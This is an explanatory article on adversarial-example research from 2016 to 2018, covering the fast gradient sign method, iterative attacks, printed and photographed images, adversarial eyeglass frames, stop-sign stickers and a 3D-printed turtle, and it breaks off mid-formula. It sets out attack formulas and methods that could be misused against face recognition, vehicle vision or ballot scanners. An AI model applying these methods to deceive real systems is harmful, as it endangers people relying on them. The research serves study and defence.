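# Google Brain's adversarial example research, 2016 to 2018: printed images, patches, reprogramming, human observers, CleverHans and the NIPS 2017 competition

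## What is an adversarial example, and what was known before 2016?

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine learning model err. In the best-known case, a change too faint for people to notice makes a program label a photograph "gibbon" instead of "panda". Between 2016 and 2018, researchers at Google Brain, a deep learning group inside Google, worked with colleagues at OpenAI and several universities on attacks that go beyond faint changes to digital files. They photographed printed adversarial images, designed stickers that fool image recognition, made a model perform a task it was not trained for, without changing the model, and tested altered pictures on human volunteers. Some of them also helped write CleverHans, a shared library of attack software, and run a public contest between attacks and defences. Nearly all of this work concerns programs that sort photographs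 into categories, and it builds on a few ideas from 2013 and 2014.

### From pixels to probabilities

A digital photograph is a grid of pixels, and each pixel holds three numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. The input images in *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks* (Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) measure 299 by 299 pixels, so each contains 268,203 numbers. An image classifier is a formula that takes these numbers and returns a probability for each category, or class, on a fixed list, such as 0.92 for "school bus". The probabilities add up to one. The formula contains many adjustable numbers, called parameters. *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs* (Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot, 2018) describes training as choosing the general shape of the formula and then setting its parameters to minimize the prediction error over a large collection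 of labelled examples.

The loss measures that error. For most classifiers it is J(x, y) = −log p(y | x), the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class y for the image x. The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9, and 4.6 when it is 0.01. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, each giving the rate at which the loss rises as one number increases slightly. Training computes the slopes for the model's parameters and adjusts the parameters to lower the loss. An attacker leaves the parameters alone, computes the slopes for the pixels and adjusts the pixels to raise the loss. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) explains the same idea with a target class, where the attacker starts with a picture of an airplane, finds the direction of change that makes "cat" more probable, and changes the picture slightly in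 that direction.

Most of the photographs and classes in this research come from ImageNet, a collection of millions of web images that paid workers labelled by hand. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the yearly contest, which began in 2010 and drew more than fifty institutions. The contest set has 1,000 classes, with roughly 1.3 million training images, 50,000 validation images and 150,000 test images, according to *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012). Some classes are very narrow, such as "Chesapeake Bay retriever", so researchers usually report two scores. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the model's most probable class is correct, and top-5 accuracy is the share for which the correct class is among its five most probable.

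Inception is Google's family of classifiers for this task. Its third version got the top class wrong on 21.2% of validation images and missed with all five guesses on 5.6%, a record when *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015) came out. Two months later, *Inception-v4, Inception-ResNet and the Impact of Residual Connections on Learning* (2016) reduced these error rates to 20.0% and 5.0%. Inception v3 was therefore still close to the best available when Google Brain's researchers began attacking it, so a weak model could not explain its failures.

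### The first attacks and the definition

People had been evading spam filters and malware detectors for years before anyone attacked a deep network. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013) developed a general gradient-based method for doing this and tested it on neural networks and support vector machines, an older kind of classifier. The attack also cast doubt on a popular idea of the time, that classifiers with curved, nonlinear boundaries would be harder to evade. Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov had proposed a detector for malicious PDF files based on that idea. According to the survey *Wild Patterns* (2017), they later used the new attack to show that nonlinear detectors fail too.

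Late in 2013 Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported the effect in deep networks that recognise photographs, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They used a general-purpose optimisation routine called L-BFGS to search for the smallest change that makes a network output a chosen wrong class. On ImageNet the changes were too small to see. The search was slow, and Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* that rounding the pixel values can sometimes undo the change, because the search stops at the smallest one that works.

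Ian Goodfellow coined the term "adversarial examples" while co-writing the 2013 paper, where it meant images with imperceptible changes. Goodfellow came to prefer the definition in OpenAI's 2017 article, which covers any input that an attacker has "intentionally designed to cause the model to make a mistake", regardless of the size of the change. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, gives the example of a phone snapshot of an apple in a mesh bag, which a state-of-the-art vision model tagged only as "material". The picture was unaltered, but it counts because Goodfellow had looked for a setting that would fool the model. An input counts even if it fails to fool the model. If only successful attacks counted, every model's error rate on adversarial examples would be 100% by definition.

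The definition does not require disagreement with human judgement either. If the task is to say whether a number is prime, the model is judged against the correct answer rather than a hurried person's guess. This example comes from *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018). The definition mattered there because the paper tested whether adversarial images can mislead people, and requiring people to notice nothing, or to remain right, would have ruled out that possibility before the experiment began.

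This broad definition is harder to apply because there is no independent authority on what a photograph shows, especially after someone has altered it. Researchers mostly use the label that people gave the original and assume it is still correct after the change. Others kept to the narrower definition. *Are Accuracy and Robustness Correlated?* (2016) excludes images with visible changes, which would rule out a brightly printed sticker.

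### The L∞ limit and the fast gradient sign method

Most studies do limit the change, and the reason has less to do with concealment than with marking the test. Somebody has to know the correct class of every altered image, and human labellers are slow and expensive. If the change is small enough to leave the class alone, the altered image can keep the original's label. Write η for the perturbation, the list of changes to all the pixel values. Its L∞ norm, or max norm, is the largest of those changes in absolute size, and the rule is

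‖η‖∞ ≤ ε

With ε = 8, an attacker may change every pixel value at once, each by up to 8 levels out of 255 in either direction. Other norms count the altered values (L0) or measure straight-line distance (L2). Goodfellow favours L∞ for images because it stops an attacker from concentrating the whole change on a few pixels, which could erase a stroke of a handwritten digit and actually turn it into another digit. He also calls the exercise a toy game, useful for basic research but remote from most real attacks. *Position* (2025), a paper on adversarial attacks against language models, still describes this game as largely unsolved.

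Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the slow search with a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

Here ∇ₓ J(x, y) is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values, and "sign" keeps only whether each slope is positive or negative. Every pixel value moves by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss.

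A simple example is a model that tells cats from dogs in images of three grey pixels. The model computes a score, s = 0.04x₁ − 0.06x₂ + 0.02x₃ − 3.5, and converts it into a probability of "cat", 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). For a picture of a cat with pixel values 100, 50 and 150, the score is 0.5 and the probability of "cat" is 0.62, so the model is right. With ε = 8, the attack runs as follows.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
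|---|---|---|---|
| Original value | 100 | 50 | 150 |
| Slope of the loss | −0.015 | +0.023 | −0.008 |
| Step (8 × sign) | −8 | +8 | −8 |
| Altered value | 92 | 58 | 142 |

The new score is −0.46, the probability of "cat" drops to 0.39, and the answer becomes "dog". The score fell by 0.96, which is 8 times the sum of the three weights' sizes (0.04 + 0.06 + 0.02). In general, with n input numbers and weights of average size m, the score moves by εmn, so the combined effect grows with n even though each individual change stays the same size. In an image of 268,203 numbers, changing each by one level would move the score by the same 0.96 even if the average weight size were under four millionths. Random noise of the same size moves the score far less, because its effects mostly cancel.

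The method was tested on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.25, it made one network misclassify 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The network that misclassified the panda as a gibbon was GoogLeNet, an early Inception network.

Goodfellow and colleagues concluded from this success that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like the linear model above. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption behind this explanation, that a network is linear in the neighbourhood of an image. It found that the original and altered images lay in different linear regions, and that the direction of the attack crossed more boundaries between regions than a random direction did. The assumption is therefore false if read strictly. The formula can still work because it needs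 only a rough linear approximation to find a useful direction for the attack.

### Knowledge, goals, transfer and training

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters, and can compute the gradient directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the parameters. Some black-box attackers can send the model trial inputs and observe its outputs, while others cannot. These terms are still in use. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Vassilev (2025) sets out the official terminology of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and in a presentation on the subject Vassilev sorts attacks into white-, gray- and black-box.

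A non-targeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack must produce a specific wrong answer chosen by the attacker, which is usually harder. An intruder trying to get through a door with face recognition needs a targeted attack, because the system must identify them as someone who is allowed in.

Black-box attacks are possible largely because of transfer, the tendency of an input made to fool one model to fool others too. An attacker can therefore build their own model, find inputs that fool it, and use them against the target. Szegedy and colleagues observed transfer between networks with different designs and between networks trained on different images. One likely reason is that models with the same task end up with similar weights. According to the competition report, the success rate varies from a few percent to almost 100%. *Are Accuracy and Robustness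 Correlated?* found relatively little transfer between ImageNet networks, but it used the smallest perturbations that cause an error. Attackers do much better when they accept larger changes and target several models at once. In 2016 results from Liu and colleagues, which Goodfellow reproduces, images were optimised against four networks with a typical change of about 17 levels, and a fifth network's accuracy on them was 6% or less.

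The most obvious defence is adversarial training, which generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the model to classify them correctly. Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to the losses on each clean image and its altered version, and kept making new altered versions as the model changed. The error rate on altered digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, although the model remained highly confident in its remaining mistakes. Twelve years later, *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still rates adversarial training as robust in tests, but notes that it scales poorly to large models, does not generalise to other kinds of attack and reduces accuracy on clean images.

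### The digital assumption, and the six works

*Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) pointed out that all earlier attacks on neural networks assumed the attacker could feed digital data straight into the model. That is possible for someone who uploads an image file to a website, but not for someone who holds a picture up to a robot's camera, because the lens, the light and the angle all change the numbers the model receives. There was good reason to expect these changes to spoil the attack. The panda's perturbation is smaller than one level out of 255, so an ordinary 8-bit image file cannot store it, as Elsayed and colleagues note. People had fooled physical systems by other means, such as garbled recordings that phones accept as voice commands, but not by making very small changes to a neural network's input.

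Alexey Kurakin and Samy Bengio of Google Brain and Goodfellow, then at OpenAI, wrote the paper that tested the assumption. Goodfellow had joined Google Brain by the time of the 2018 papers. The first CleverHans report, *cleverhans v0.1* by Goodfellow, Papernot and McDaniel (2016), has no Google Brain author and presents CleverHans as a collaboration between OpenAI and Pennsylvania State University. Google Brain organised the competition, but 20 of the competition report's 23 authors worked elsewhere. Only the reprogramming paper and the sticker paper, *Adversarial Patch* by Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), list nobody from outside Google.

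| Work | Date | Authors | Affiliations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed images | July 2016 | Kurakin, Goodfellow, Bengio | Google Brain; OpenAI (Goodfellow) |
| CleverHans, first report | October 2016 | Goodfellow, Papernot, McDaniel | OpenAI (Goodfellow); Pennsylvania State University |
| NIPS competition | Contest 2017, report 2018 | Kurakin, Goodfellow, Bengio and 20 others | Google Brain; Tsinghua, Johns Hopkins and Yale universities; Baidu, Snap, Sony, Microsoft, Smule and Preferred Networks; one independent |
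| Adversarial patch | December 2017 | Brown, Mané, Roy, Abadi, Gilmer | Google |
| Human observers | February 2018 | Elsayed, Shankar, Cheung, Papernot, Kurakin, Goodfellow, Sohl-Dickstein | Google Brain; Stanford (Shankar); UC Berkeley (Cheung); Pennsylvania State University (Papernot) |
| Adversarial reprogramming | June 2018 | Elsayed, Goodfellow, Sohl-Dickstein | Google Brain |

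## Do adversarial images still work after being printed and photographed?

Many do, but the attack that fools the model most reliably as a digital file is also the one that printing and photography spoil most often. Kurakin and colleagues found this in 2016 and presented the work at an ICLR workshop the following year. They printed altered ImageNet pictures on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone and ran the photographs through Inception v3, whose parameters they knew. They altered the pictures with the fast gradient sign method, which they call the "fast" method, and with two new methods that replace its single large step with many small ones.

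### Two attacks that work in small steps

The basic iterative method starts from the original image X and repeats a small version of the fast step:

X₀ = X

Xₙ₊₁ = Clip( Xₙ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(Xₙ, y)) )

Here α is the size of each step. Kurakin and colleagues set it to 1, so each step changes a pixel value by one level on the 0 to 255 scale. If a value moves more than ε from its start, clipping returns it to the edge of the allowed range. Clipping also keeps every value between 0 and 255. With ε = 8, a pixel value that starts at 100 must stay between 92 and 108, and one that starts at 250 must stay between 242 and 255. The attacker recomputes the gradient after every step and can adjust the direction of the next one, whereas the fast method uses only the gradient at the original image.

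The number of steps is the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε.

| ε | ε + 4 | 1.25ε | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| 8 | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| 16 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

This gives every pixel value enough steps to reach its limit, with between one and four to spare, and keeps the computing cost manageable.

The basic method accepts any wrong answer. With classes as narrow as ImageNet's, the result is often a dull mistake, such as one breed of sled dog for another. The iterative least-likely class method aims for something more dramatic. The attacker first looks up the class that the model considers least probable for the original image, y_LL, and then moves towards it:

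Xₙ₊₁ = Clip( Xₙ − α · sign(∇ₓ J(Xₙ, y_LL)) )

The sign in front of α is now a minus because J measures the loss for the wrong class, and the attacker wants to lower that loss. For a picture of a dog, the least likely class might be an airplane. The step size and the number of steps stay the same. (A later variant adds momentum, which carries part of each step's direction over into the next.)

On digital files, the least-likely class method was clearly the strongest of the three. The fast method roughly halved Inception v3's top-1 accuracy on ImageNet's validation images even at the smallest ε, but raising ε as far as 32 reduced accuracy little further. The least-likely class method made the model misclassify most images at quite small values of ε. For the printing experiment, Kurakin and colleagues kept ε at or below 16 because people see changes of that size as slight noise, if they notice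 them at all.

### Printing, photographing and cropping

Each printed page held several pairs of pictures, each with a clean image and its adversarial version, and had a QR code in every corner. A Ricoh office printer printed the pages at 600 dots per inch. One of the experimenters photographed each page by hand with a Nexus 5X phone, in ordinary indoor light and with the camera pointing roughly straight at the paper. The experimenters deliberately did not control the angle, distance or lighting precisely, to allow small accidental variations that might ruin a perturbation that depends on exact pixel values.

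Software then found the four QR codes, stretched the photograph so that the codes landed in fixed positions, cut out each picture as a square of the original size, and passed it to the classifier. If the software could not read all four codes, it discarded the whole photograph. This usually removed 3% to 6% of the images in a test, and never more than 10%.

Kurakin and colleagues tested all three attacks at ε = 2, 4, 8 and 16, and ran each combination twice with 102 images. In the average case, they chose images at random to estimate how well an attacker would do with an arbitrary image. In the prefiltered case, they kept only images that the model classified correctly when clean and wrongly after the attack, on both the top-1 and top-5 measures, and with a probability of at least 0.8 for its top answer. An attacker who has the model can do this filtering before printing anything, so the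 prefiltered case should represent a more dangerous attacker.

### The destruction rate

Kurakin and colleagues defined the destruction rate, d, to measure how often a transformation, here printing and photography, undoes an attack. Among the images that the model classifies correctly when clean and wrongly after the attack, d is the fraction that it classifies correctly again after the transformation. Accuracy on the photographs is not enough to calculate this, because the model gets some clean pictures wrong and some attacks fail from the start.

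Suppose an attacker alters ten pictures. The model classifies eight of the originals correctly, and the attack fools it on five of those. After printing and photography, the model is right again on two of the five, so the destruction rate is 2/5, or 40%. This rate excludes the two pictures the model never recognised and the three on which the attack failed. Accuracy counts all ten adversarial photographs, so if the model still recognises those three but not the other two, its accuracy is 5/10, or 50%.

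These are the top-1 results at ε = 16:

| Attack and case | Accuracy on clean photographs | Accuracy on adversarial files | Accuracy on adversarial photographs | Destruction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, average | 79.8% | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% |
| Basic iterative, average | 72.9% | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% |
| Least-likely class, average | 71.1% | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% |
| Fast, prefiltered | 81.8% | 0% | 5.1% | 5.1% |
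| Basic iterative, prefiltered | 93.3% | 0% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| Least-likely class, prefiltered | 95.8% | 0% | 87.5% | 87.5% |

The clean photographs matter because photography alone causes errors. In the average case the model missed about 20% of the clean photographs that accompanied the fast attack, and about 29% of those that accompanied the least-likely class attack. Against that baseline, the fast attack cost the model 43 percentage points and the least-likely class attack only 11. In the prefiltered case the costs were 77 and 8 points. (There the destruction rate always equals the accuracy on adversarial photographs, since every image started as a successful attack.)

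Smaller perturbations reduced accuracy less. In the average case at ε = 2, the fast attack lowered accuracy on photographs from 65.7% to 54.5%. At ε = 4, the least-likely class attack lowered it by only one point, from 76.8% to 75.8%. Differences of this size are hard to interpret with about 100 images per test. Accuracy on photographs of clean images ranged from 63.7% to 79.8% across the average-case tests because each test used different images and photographs. The gap between the fast and least-likely class attacks is much larger than this variation, and it appeared at all four values of ε.

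In the slides for their talk *Physical Adversarial Examples*, Kurakin and Goodfellow summarise the outcome as up to 87% of images remaining misclassified. This matches the fast method's 12.5% destruction rate in the average case, and means that about 87% of the images that had fooled the model as files still fooled it as photographs. Among all the randomly chosen pictures, the model got about 64% wrong, and it would have got around a fifth wrong without any attack.

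### Why the strongest digital attacks survived worst

Kurakin and colleagues suggest that the iterative methods find subtler perturbations, which the camera is more likely to destroy. The fast method changes every pixel in one coarse step, whereas the iterative methods repeatedly adjust each pixel to account for changes already made to others, so their result can depend on exact relations between neighbouring pixels. Printing turns pixels into dots of ink, and a camera blends neighbouring points and adds noise, so these fine relations are lost first.

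The size of the perturbation is part of the explanation. For *Accessorize to a Crime*, a 2016 study of face recognition, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues printed and scanned perturbations and found an average error of 22.9 per pixel. Their own digital attacks on whole faces had needed an average change of only 1.7, so they concluded that such faint changes were unlikely to work in practice. But the fast method succeeded with changes of 16 levels, which is also less than 22.9, so the size of the error cannot be all that matters. If a printer makes a whole page darker, every pixel value is off by a large amount, but the pattern that misleads the model is still there.

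Prefiltering, which discards every attack that failed on the digital file, made the fast method more effective but the two iterative methods less so. Accuracy on adversarial photographs fell from 36.4% to 5.1% for the fast method, but rose from 49.0% to 60.0% and from 60.0% to 87.5% for the iterative ones. Kurakin and colleagues had not expected this rise. Their explanation is that an iterative attack often reaches very high confidence through fine adjustments between pixels, so a filter that requires high confidence selects the most fragile perturbations.

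The results on clean photographs suggest another possible cause. With the iterative methods, prefiltering also raised accuracy on clean photographs, from a little over 70% to 93.3% and 95.8%. The filter had evidently selected pictures that the model recognises easily even in a photograph. Such pictures tend to return to their correct class once the camera has weakened the perturbation. With the fast method, prefiltering hardly changed clean accuracy. Measured against clean photographs, the basic iterative attack lowered accuracy more in the prefiltered case (33 points) than in the average case (24 points). The destruction rates still went up for both iterative methods, so the original explanation may well be right, but the experiment cannot separate the two causes.

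Later research on voting machines also found that attacks that work on digital images can fail after printing. On a US paper ballot, voters fill in a small bubble beside a name, and a classifier could decide whether each bubble is filled. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Manicke and colleagues (2025) added faint patterns to 500 blank bubbles so that classifiers would count them as votes. With ε = 16, all six classifiers misread every digital image. After the bubbles were printed and scanned, a support vector machine still misread all of them, and CaiT, a transformer network, misread 86%. Two others misread 16% and 4%, and the remaining two, including the widely used VGG-16, misread none.

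In *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems*, Kamal, Eada and colleagues (2026) printed and scanned 144,000 adversarial bubbles, using six attacks on four classifiers. On VGG-16 and a second convolutional network, the L∞ attack with ε = 16 fooled both models on every digital image but on none of the printed ones. An L1 attack, which limits the sum of all the changes and so can concentrate them on fewer pixels, worked best after printing against three of the four classifiers. Kamal and colleagues found no link between how faithfully a pattern printed and how effective it was.

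Both ballot studies differ from the 2016 experiment. Their images are grey, measure 40 by 50 pixels and belong to only two classes. The printers were black-and-white laser models, which imitate grey with patterns of black dots. The scans also passed through a denoising network trained to undo the effects of printing. The attacks in *Busting the Paper Ballot* did not account for this network, so some of the failures may be due to the denoiser rather than to printing and scanning. The studies still support the practical lesson from 2016 that an attack's success rate on files is a poor guide to its success rate on paper.

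### Blur, noise and compression

Photographing a print changes the image in many ways at once. To separate these effects, Kurakin and colleagues took adversarial versions of 1,000 validation images and applied one artificial change at a time: brightness, contrast, Gaussian blur, Gaussian noise or JPEG compression.

Changing brightness and contrast had little effect on the attacks. The destruction rate stayed below 5% for the fast and basic iterative methods and below 20% for the least-likely class method. These changes shift or stretch all the pixel values together and leave the adversarial pattern largely intact. Blur, noise and compression disturb fine detail, and they destroyed far more of the adversarial images, up to 80% or 90% for the iterative methods. As with the printed images, the fast method was the most robust and the least-likely class method the most fragile.

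Destruction rates were usually higher on the top-5 measure than on top-1. In the average-case photographs, the fast method at ε = 16 had a destruction rate of 40.0% on top-5 and 12.5% on top-1. Photographing the print undoes a top-5 attack if the correct class returns anywhere among the first five answers, but it undoes a top-1 attack only if the correct class returns to first place.

### The phone demonstration and the limits of the test

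All these measurements used the same model that the attacker had used to make the images. Kurakin and colleagues also tried a black-box attack on a free demonstration app that classifies objects in a phone's camera view and runs a different network. For several pictures, the app's label changed from right to wrong when they moved the phone from a clean print to an adversarial one. In the published example, the app labelled a clean print of a washing machine "washer" and mislabelled the adversarial prints.

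They repeated the demonstration live at GeekPwn 2016, a hacking event. TechNode's *GeekPwn 2018 so you think you can fool AI* (2018), which invites contestants to attack AI systems at a later edition, mentions Goodfellow's part in the 2016 demonstration. The demonstration shows that adversarial images can still transfer after being printed and photographed, but nobody measured the app's success rate over a large set of images, so how often this happens is unknown.

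The main experiment also favored the attack in several ways. The pictures were flat and filled their squares, the camera faced them almost directly, and software used the QR codes to remove most of the remaining distortion before classification. A camera on a robot or a car has no QR codes to work from, and it records objects from changing angles and distances. The attacker also controlled every pixel of the picture, including the background, which is rarely possible with a real object.

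On a slide headed "Don't panic!", Kurakin and Goodfellow give reasons not to overstate the findings. They had full access to the model, the 87% figure applies to only one method, and adversarial training could make that method less effective. Many of the errors were harmless mix-ups between dog breeds. They also say it is very hard to make the model give one specific wrong answer. The experiment measured only whether the model was right, so an image aimed at the least likely class counted as a success if it produced any wrong answer.

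### Eyeglass frames that fool face recognition

A few months later, Sharif and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University and the University of North Carolina, got around some of these limits by using visible changes instead of faint ones. They printed a colourful pattern on glossy photo paper, cut it out and stuck it to the front of a real pair of glasses. The frames cover about 6.5% of the face image, but glasses are a normal thing to wear. Printing a set of frames cost about 22 cents.

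The attack was a white-box one, and the method prepares the pattern for the camera in advance. Gradient descent looks for the frame colours r that minimise

Σ loss(x + r, t) + κ₁ · TV(r) + κ₂ · NPS(r)

where t is the person whom the wearer wants to impersonate. The sum runs over a set of different photographs x of the wearer, so the pattern cannot depend on the exact pixels of one picture. At every step the computer also moves the frames by up to three pixels and turns them by up to four degrees, because real glasses slip. TV, or total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. Keeping it low gives smooth patches of colour, which a camera captures better than fine detail. NPS, the non-printability score, is high for colours that the printer cannot reproduce. To calculate it, Sharif and colleagues printed a palette, photographed it and reduced the printable colours to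 a set of 30. They set κ₁ to 0.15 and κ₂ to 0.25. A wearer who only wants to avoid recognition uses the same formula, but maximises the loss for their own identity.

The first three authors wore the frames in front of two face recognition networks, one trained on 10 people and the other on 143. They tried to make each network identify them as someone else, no matter whom, and succeeded in 97% to 100% of the photographs in five of the six tests. In the sixth they succeeded in 80%, and only with larger frames that covered 10% of the image. The wearer in that test was the only one of the ten people who wore glasses in the training set, which may have led the network to associate glasses with that person.

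Success at impersonation varied much more. Four of the six attempts succeeded in 88% to 100% of the photographs, and the other two in about 16%. In the 88% case, the network identified a man as the actress Milla Jovovich. Operators of such systems often accept a match only above a minimum probability. Under that rule, the success rate fell to 48% for the Jovovich impersonation and to zero for the two weakest attempts, while two others stayed at 100%.

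The impersonations are more convincing evidence than the tests of avoiding recognition. The networks had recognised all three people correctly before the attack, but the people wore no frames in those comparison photographs, so the tests of avoiding recognition don't separate the effect of the pattern from the effect of wearing any thick, bright glasses. Frames without an adversarial pattern can sometimes prevent recognition. When Sharif and colleagues added randomly coloured frames to digital images and sent them to Face++, a commercial service, it immediately failed to recognise some of the faces. But random colours would be unlikely to make a network identify the wearer as one chosen celebrity in every photograph.

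| | Printed ImageNet pictures | Eyeglass frames |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Slight noise at most | Plainly visible, but ordinary as an object |
| Area changed | The whole picture | About 6.5% of the face image, 10% for one wearer |
| Allowance for printer and camera | None | Several photographs, small movements, smooth and printable colours |
| Measured goal | Any wrong answer | Any wrong answer, or a chosen person |
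| Scale | 102 images per test, 24 tests | 3 wearers, 12 tests |

The conditions were still narrow. The wearers stood at a fixed distance in a room without outside windows, kept a neutral expression and moved their heads only slightly. Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2019) later produced more robust and less conspicuous frames in *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives*. Standard attacks do not consistently survive larger changes of viewpoint, so Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues developed a more general method, expectation over transformation, in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*.

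## How can an attack survive changes of angle, distance and light?

A car approaching a stop sign photographs it many times from changing distances and angles. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that this protects self-driving cars from printed attacks. A pattern might fool the car at one distance, but a majority vote over many frames would outweigh a few errors. The attacks of the time did mostly fail when the view changed. Within about a week, though, OpenAI published a method for designing one pattern to work across a range of views.

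### Stop signs seen from a moving car

Lu and colleagues, at the University of Illinois, attacked YOLO, a detector. Unlike a classifier, a detector searches a scene for objects, draws a box around each and labels it. They cropped the stop signs out of 100 photographs taken from a car window and made three adversarial versions of each sign. Their changes (ε = 51 for the fast method) were much larger than Kurakin and colleagues had allowed. Then they printed the signs on A4 paper and photographed them from two distances, to imitate a full-size sign a few metres away.

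| Printed sign | Detected at 0.5 m | Detected at 1.5 m | Destruction rate at 0.5 m | Destruction rate at 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 65% | 28% | – | – |
| Fast | 57% | 29% | 78% | 82% |
| Iterative | 29% | 27% | 32% | 86% |
| L-BFGS | 34% | 33% | 51% | 93% |

At half a metre the iterative attack cut detection by more than half. At 1.5 metres it made almost no difference, but this is weak evidence that distance stops the attack, because YOLO detected only 28% of the clean signs from there. The fast-method patterns that Lu and colleagues designed against a separate traffic sign classifier worked better from further away. At 1.5 metres YOLO detected 7% of the signs with these patterns and 30% of the clean ones, while at half a metre it detected 47% and 67%. These patterns were coarser, which probably made them easier for the camera to pick up at a distance.

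For a more realistic test, Lu and colleagues fixed printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. YOLO labelled one altered sign a "sports ball" in two frames and recognised it as a stop sign in all the others. In the lab, it labelled another a "toilet" from one angle at about 20 centimetres. The researchers admit that their angle test was simple and their attack inefficient, since it tried to suppress all of YOLO's outputs instead of only its score for stop signs. They left open whether anyone could make a pattern that works from most viewpoints.

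### Expectation over transformation

Athalye (2017), in *Robust adversarial inputs*, agreed that ordinary attacks are fragile. Inception v3 labelled an altered picture of a cat "desktop computer", but enlarging the picture by 0.2% was enough to bring back "tabby cat". The remedy was to include such changes in the optimisation. Athalye and colleagues call this expectation over transformation, and their first version of it looks for the altered image x′ that solves

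maximise E_{t∼T} [ log P(ŷ | t(x′)) ], subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

T is the range of transformations the attacker expects, such as every zoom from 1 to 5 with equal probability. t is one transformation drawn from T, and t(x′) is the image after that transformation. P(ŷ | t(x′)) is the probability the model then gives the attacker's target class ŷ. E is the average over all draws, and the condition on the right is the usual limit on the change to each pixel value. Nobody can try every transformation, so at each step the computer draws a random sample, computes the gradient for each draw and averages the results.

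The best pattern for one view can be a bad choice overall. Suppose an attacker may change two grey pixels by amounts a and b, each up to 8 levels lighter or darker. In all three views the target class starts with a score s of −1, which gives it a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) = 0.27. The same change affects the score differently in each view, because a pixel that stands out close up blends into its neighbours from further away.

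| View | Change in score | Probability of target with a = +8, b = −8 | Probability of target with a = +8, b = +8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 0.5a − 0.2b | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Middle | 0.1a + 0.3b | 0.07 | 0.90 |
| Far | 0.1a + 0.2b | 0.14 | 0.80 |
| Average log probability | | −1.54 | −0.18 |

An attacker who considers only the near view will darken the second pixel and reach 99%, but that change works against the attack in the other two views. Brightening both pixels gives somewhat lower confidence up close but succeeds in all three views. The logarithm strengthens the preference for brightening both, because a probability near zero lowers the score far more than a rise from 0.80 to 0.99 increases it.

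Athalye and colleagues compared three ways of making Inception v3 label a cat "oil filter" at any zoom from 1 to 5. An ordinary iterative attack worked only at zoom 1. An attack optimised for five fixed zooms (1, 2, 3, 4 and 5) worked at those five but failed in between, so a pattern can evidently overfit to a few views as well as to one. Only an attack optimised over zooms sampled at random from the whole range worked throughout.

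No solution exists if ε is too small or T is too broad. For instance, no pattern can survive a transformation that replaces every pixel with a random value. The method also doesn't guarantee that an attack will work on views outside T.

### The 3D-printed turtle

The same objective works for solid objects. The attacker optimises the colours on the object's surface, and each transformation renders the object from a new viewpoint. For their printed objects, Athalye and colleagues allowed any rotation, brightness from half to double, and some camera noise. They found that even good 3D printers reproduce colours badly, so they added random colour shifts to the transformations instead of trying to correct the printer.

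They then printed a toy turtle designed to make a standard ImageNet classifier label it a rifle, and took 100 photographs while walking around it and moving it up and down. The classifier labelled 82 of the photographs "rifle", 16 as something else incorrect, and only 2 as a turtle. Many of the other incorrect labels were close to the target, such as "revolver" and "holster". Similarly, the classifier often labelled a printed baseball "coffee" or "bakery" when the target was "espresso".

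This is a strong answer to the objection about angles, even though people chose the viewpoints rather than drawing them at random. It is a weaker answer about distance, because the simulated camera stayed between 2.5 and 3.0 units from the object, whereas a car's distance from a sign shrinks from many metres to almost nothing.

### Stickers on a stop sign

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) tested distance more thoroughly in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*. Neither their work nor the turtle was a Google Brain project. Most of the sticker researchers worked at the University of Michigan, the University of Washington or UC Berkeley. The turtle came from MIT, although the first version of the turtle paper also listed an OpenAI affiliation for Athalye.

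Eykholt and colleagues thought that simulation alone might miss subtle physical effects, so they combined it with real photographs of a sign. Their attack solves

minimise λ‖M · δ‖ + NPS + E_{xᵢ} [ J( f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M · δ)), y* ) ]

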